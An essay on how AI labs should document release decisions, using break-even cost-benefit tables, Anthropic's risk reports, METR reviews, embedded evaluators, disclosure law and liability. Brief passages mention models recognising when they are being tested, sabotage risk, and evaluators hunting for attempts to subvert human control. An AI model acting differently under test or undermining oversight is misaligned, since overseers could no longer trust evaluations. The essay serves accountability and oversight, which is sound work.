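Suppose a lab has finished a model that might help people make biological weapons. Holding the release for six weeks to improve its filters would cost $1.5 billion, and staff think it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. Instead of first arguing about how bad the catastrophe would be, the lab can calculate how bad it would have to be for the hold to be worthwhile:

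$1.5 billion / 0.002 = $750 billion.

At $10 million a life, that is 75,000 lives. The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even loss | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $750 billion | 75,000 |
| Cut in risk is ten times smaller | $7.5 trillion | 750,000 |
| Original estimate, disproportion factor of ten | $75 billion | 7,500 |
| Cut ten times smaller, disproportion factor of ten | $750 billion | 75,000 |

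Countries reported about 7 million deaths from Covid-19. If the lab fears an epidemic on that scale, it should hold the model even if it has overestimated the reduction in risk by a factor of 90. If it fears a botnet that would do $300 billion of damage, holding the model is worth only $600 million, so cost-benefit analysis favours release, though applying a disproportion factor of ten would still favour the hold.

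A fixed limit could forbid the release. If the remaining 0.3 percent risk fell within a single year, it would be 15 times the HSE's ceiling for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The six-week hold would not be enough, and the lab would have to add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

The figures also depend on what the lab compares the hold with, so the record should list the options it rejected:

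| Option | Cost to the lab | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | None | 0.5% |
| Sell only to vetted customers for six weeks | $0.6 billion | 0.35% |
| Hold for six weeks | $1.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Never release | $20 billion | 0% |

Compared with selling to vetted customers, the hold costs an extra $0.9 billion and lowers the risk by only another 0.05 percentage points. Its break-even loss rises to $1.8 trillion, or 180,000 lives. An epidemic like Covid-19 would still cause far greater losses, but comparing the hold only with immediate release would have overstated its value for money.

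In the last row, scrapping the model would cost $18.5 billion more than the hold and remove the remaining 0.3 points, with a break-even of about 620,000 lives. A lab that held the model because it feared 7 million deaths would therefore need to explain why it planned to release it at all. It might answer that customers would lose far more than the lab would, or that a rival would soon sell an equally dangerous model, which would make the zero in the table wrong. Either answer may be good, but the lab should record it so that people can challenge it.

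For each estimate, the lab should record who made it, its range and the reasoning behind it. The head of safeguards might have estimated the cut at 0.2 points, while an outside biologist put it at 0.02. The finance chief might have estimated the cost at between $0.8 billion and $2 billion, after allowing for customers who would wait. The lab should record the biologist's figure as a dissent, in their own words, rather than average it with the other estimate. It should do the same for a product manager who expects a rival to release a similar model within three weeks.

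Nobody will observe whether the risk fell from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent, so the lab should add predictions it can check. For example, it might predict that the improved filter will reduce successful attacks from 20 per 1,000 attempts to 5. If testers still succeed 15 times per 1,000, the hold has improved safety much less than the lab assumed.

Finally, the record should state what would change the decision. The lab might release early if testers failed to break the filter in 2,000 hours, extend the hold if they found a general way round it, and reconsider if a rival released a comparable model. It should write the condition about rivals in advance, because competitive pressure is the easiest excuse to make later. The lab could file a dated copy of the record with an outside evaluator before announcing anything, to show that it hadn't written the record after the fact.

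### Anthropic's risk reports

Among the labs' public documents, Anthropic's risk reports come closest to such a record. The company's experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

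The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the options it rejected, their drawbacks or its staff's criticisms. The criticisms go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But there is a precedent for publishing them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by two named colleagues and an independent review by METR.

The reports do contain admissions that Anthropic could have left out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap, ending in April, in the use of its classifiers against biological weapons. Mowshowitz, initially sceptical of the reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

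The same report raised Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can't easily tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from some other kinds is "likely to be mitigated". Combining such claims makes the result even vaguer. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each described as "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 percent will put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, while one who takes it to mean 30 percent will put it at 2.7 percent. Even wide numerical ranges would show readers where they disagreed with the company.

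### Right answers with weak support

METR's reviews show why the reasoning in a record matters as well as the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

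METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A lab that reaches the right answer without enough evidence has been lucky, and may be wrong about the next model.

In an earlier review, published in March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found weak reasoning in places and warned that the test results might be less reliable because models can recognise when they are being tested. A decision record that relies on a test should therefore state how the lab checked whether the model knew it was being tested.

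Anthropic must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the company both concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and heavily redacts the report. Williams and Freund, writing before the trust could require a review, complained that the company was in effect "grading its own homework". In a full review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

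### Evaluators inside the labs

A reviewer who sees only a finished report can't tell what the lab left out. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company, where they would see more. They would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

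OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. They may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

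Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

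The point about authority is right, and the comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is, since a bank, unlike a lab, can't dismiss its supervisor. On independence, Anthropic's policy for risk report reviewers does exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff. An evaluator who can't stop a release can still be a useful witness. Someone inside the lab could confirm that the biologist dissented, or that the cheaper option was under consideration.

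Outside evaluation works only if the evaluator can report what it found. Anthropic says it heavily redacted METR's study of research at the company to avoid helping other developers. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. That scrutiny is the best available answer to worries that evaluators are too friendly to the labs, but redactions this heavy largely prevent it.

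### What labs must disclose by law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.1% of the $1.5 billion hold.

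The EU's code of practice goes further and requires signatories to justify their safety margins to a regulator, though the public may see only a summary. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Neither system requires a lab to publish what it would have had to give up to be safer, so a lab can comply fully without revealing the trade-off.

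### False precision

Critics can fairly say that "0.5 percent" looks like a measurement when it is somebody's opinion. The survey that METR criticised shows how a number can make an argument seem better supported than it is. Staff who want to release a model can also adjust the estimates until the calculation favours release.

A lab that refuses to write numbers down is still relying on a guess about them. If it pays $1.5 billion for a hold, it has implicitly decided that avoiding the danger is worth at least that much, and if it releases at once, it has decided that avoiding the danger is worth less. Break-even figures make this guess explicit without requiring the lab to know the right answer. They also show whether a rough estimate is enough to decide, as with the epidemic, or whether the decision depends on a precise one, as with the botnet. In the second case, the lab should say that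 it couldn't decide from the numbers alone and explain how it did decide.

### Lawsuits

A company that writes down the value it placed on other people's lives may have to defend that figure to a jury. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely if they had weighed costs against lives. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. One suit cites company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Given these risks, a cautious lawyer might well advise staff not to put such trade-offs in writing.

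Yet American negligence law often uses a similar calculation. Under a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. A lab that withheld its model could use the record in its defence, but if it released the model despite its own figures, the record could be used against it. That seems a good reason for the public to want such records. Legislators could reduce the incentive to avoid keeping them by letting labs file them confidentially with a regulator and by penalising labs that keep none.

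### Judging risks to other people

Carefully recording a trade-off doesn't give a lab the right to risk other people's lives. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, accusing Anthropic of racing to build technology that the company itself warns could escape human control. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), So8res isn't sure whether it can be moral to build such a technology on the grounds that competitors would be more careless. But So8res thinks anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

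The objection is correct about who should set the limit, and Anthropic partly concedes the point. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Similarly, in the Edwards case, the mine owner had to weigh the trade-off, but a court decided whether it had done so properly.

Until someone has that power over AI labs, the labs will keep making these decisions whether or not they write them down. A lab that takes the objection seriously would publish enough for others to dispute its estimates, and would support giving a regulator the power to overrule it. It would also leave its shareholders' gains out of the benefits it weighs against strangers' lives, or at least list them separately, so that readers could see whether the case for release holds without them.
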